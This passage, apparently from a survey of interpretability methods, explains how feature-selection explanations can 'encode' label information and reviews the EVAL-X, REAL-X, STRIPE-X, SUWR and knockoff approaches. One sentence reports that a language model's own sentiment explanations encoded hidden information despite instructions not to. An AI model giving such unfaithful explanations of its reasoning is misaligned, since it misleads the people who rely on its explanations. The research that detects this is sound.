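Researchers call a selection that carries extra information about the response "encoding". Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give this idea a general definition. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector chooses the set of features $v$ and 0 otherwise. The selection is encoding if, for some choices and values that occur with positive probability,

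$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a.$$

In words, someone who already knows the selected values learns more about the response from the fact that the selector chose those features.

A selection can differ between inputs without encoding. If the hospital's list contains only the bedside reading when it is above 4, and both the reading and age otherwise, the choice depends only on the reading, which is always listed. Knowing which features were selected therefore adds no information beyond their values. Similarly, context-dependent gates do not encode if the explanation states the context along with the selected features.

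Puli and colleagues test existing scores on an example with three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. If $c = 1$, the response equals $a$ with probability 0.9. If $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. One selector shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. The value of $a$ alone predicts the response with probability 0.7, because $c$ could be either value. Knowing that the selector chose $a$ reveals that $c = 1$ and raises this probability to 0.9, so the selection encodes information about the response beyond the value of $a$.

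The removal test with retraining, described earlier, gives this selection the best possible score, because the remaining coin and $c$ contain no information about the response. EVAL-X is better in one respect, because Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But when the number of features is limited, there may be no selection that achieves that score. The table gives the average log probability that an ideal evaluator assigns to the response (higher is better).

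| Features shown | EVAL-X score | Encoding? |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the coin it points to | −0.33 | No |
| Only the coin it points to | −0.44 | Yes |
| Always $a$ | −0.61 | No |
| Always $c$ | −0.69 | No |

If the explanation may contain only one feature, the encoding selection scores highest. The same can happen in REAL-X when its penalty is too strong. With a penalty per feature between about 0.12 and 0.25, its ideal selector would select one coin and leave out $c$. Jethani and colleagues used penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 on their synthetic data, where REAL-X always selected the control-flow feature.

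Puli and colleagues therefore measure the encoding itself with

$$\mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\big[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\big],$$

the average mutual information between the selector's choice and the response once the selected values are known. It is zero exactly when the selection does not encode. For the three coins it is about 0.10, and for pixels A and B it is $\log 2$, or 0.69. In practice, analysts have to estimate it from data, and a poor estimate can miss some encoding.

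Their new score, STRIPE-X, ranks every selection that does not encode above every selection that does, so a selector that always shows $c$, which on its own carries no information about the response, ranks above one that shows the relevant coin. A high rank therefore does not mean that the explanation is informative.

### Words that match the verdict

Encoding is harder to notice in text, because the selected words can look like good reasons for the prediction. Puli and colleagues imagine a review in which the writer had a terrible day and found the film "not great". A selector can use "not great" to identify the review as negative and then show only "terrible", which describes the writer's day but is a stronger sign of a negative review when seen alone.

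*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that such words can score well. For each film review, one of its methods selects words typical of the label the classifier predicted, without analyzing how the classifier reached that prediction. With ten words per review, the EVAL-X accuracy was 83.7%, high enough that the test would not flag encoding.

This weakens the human evidence for L2X. Participants in that study read only the ten selected words from each review, so they would probably have agreed with the classifier even if the selector had first predicted its label and then chosen words to match.

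Language models that write their own explanations have the same problem. According to the abstract of the published version of *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, the researchers asked a language model to explain the sentiment of film reviews without encoding, but STRIPE-X detected encoding in the explanations.

### Revealing one feature at a time

In a doctoral thesis at Delft, *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*, Lyu (2025) applied interpretable models to search engines and then questioned whether the models' explanations were faithful. Lyu distinguished label leakage, in which the selection passes on information about the label, from feature leakage, in which it passes on information about unselected features.

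The thesis proposes sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR). SUWR starts with every feature hidden and reveals them one at a time. It decides which feature to reveal next, and whether to stop, using only the values revealed so far, and it never hides a revealed feature again. In the three-coin example, it can reveal $c$ first and then $a$ or $b$, depending on the value of $c$. It cannot use $c = 1$ as the reason to show only $a$, because it would have to look at $c$ and then hide it.

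This rules out encoding by construction, because every decision leading to a final set $v$ uses only the values of features in $v$. Given the selection rule, the probability of choosing $v$ therefore depends only on those values, not on hidden values or the label. Lyu proves that SUWR has no leakage and conjectures that every selection rule without leakage has this form if all combinations of feature values are possible.

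SUWR's lists can be longer as a result. A selector that receives the whole image can select the informative pixels directly, while SUWR may have to reveal several uninformative pixels first, and these stay on the list. REAL-X can produce shorter lists, but its protection against encoding depends on the penalty.

### Error control for a single case

A feature can be a false discovery for one patient without being one for the population. In the example with two groups, feature 1 affects the response only in group 1. Listing it for a patient in group 2 is an error for that patient, but it does not raise the FDR because the feature is not null in the population.

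Part of the knockoff argument still applies to single cases. An analyst could train a network on features and their knockoffs, compute the importance of each for one patient, and apply the knockoff+ rule to the differences between each feature's importance and its knockoff's. If a feature is null in the population, the sign of its difference is still random, because the swap argument also applies to the patient's own values. For a patient drawn at random, this would limit the expected share of null features among those selected.

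But it would not limit the share of features that matter only to other patients. Exchanging feature 1 with its knockoff changes the data, because the response depends on feature 1 in group 1. A network that has learned the boundary between the groups imperfectly may give feature 1 some weight in group 2 and its knockoff none. Feature 1 would then tend to have a positive statistic for patients in group 2, whom it does not affect. Knockoff+ also has a minimum list length, which is a problem because an explanation of one case usually aims for a handful of features.

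Testing whether a feature matters to one patient's actual risk is also difficult because the data contain only one outcome for that patient. Usually nobody else has exactly the same features, so any test has to assume that similar patients have similar risks. Claims about the network's output for one patient are easier to test because researchers can run the network again with changed inputs, as Burns and colleagues do.

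Encoding could go undetected even if the FDR were low for each case. In one of Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data sets, the sign of feature 11 decides which of two groups of features determines the response, so feature 11 matters for every example. Of the features that INVASE selected, 1.3% were irrelevant, compared with 10.7% for REAL-X. But INVASE omitted feature 11 for 59% of the examples, while REAL-X selected it for all of them.
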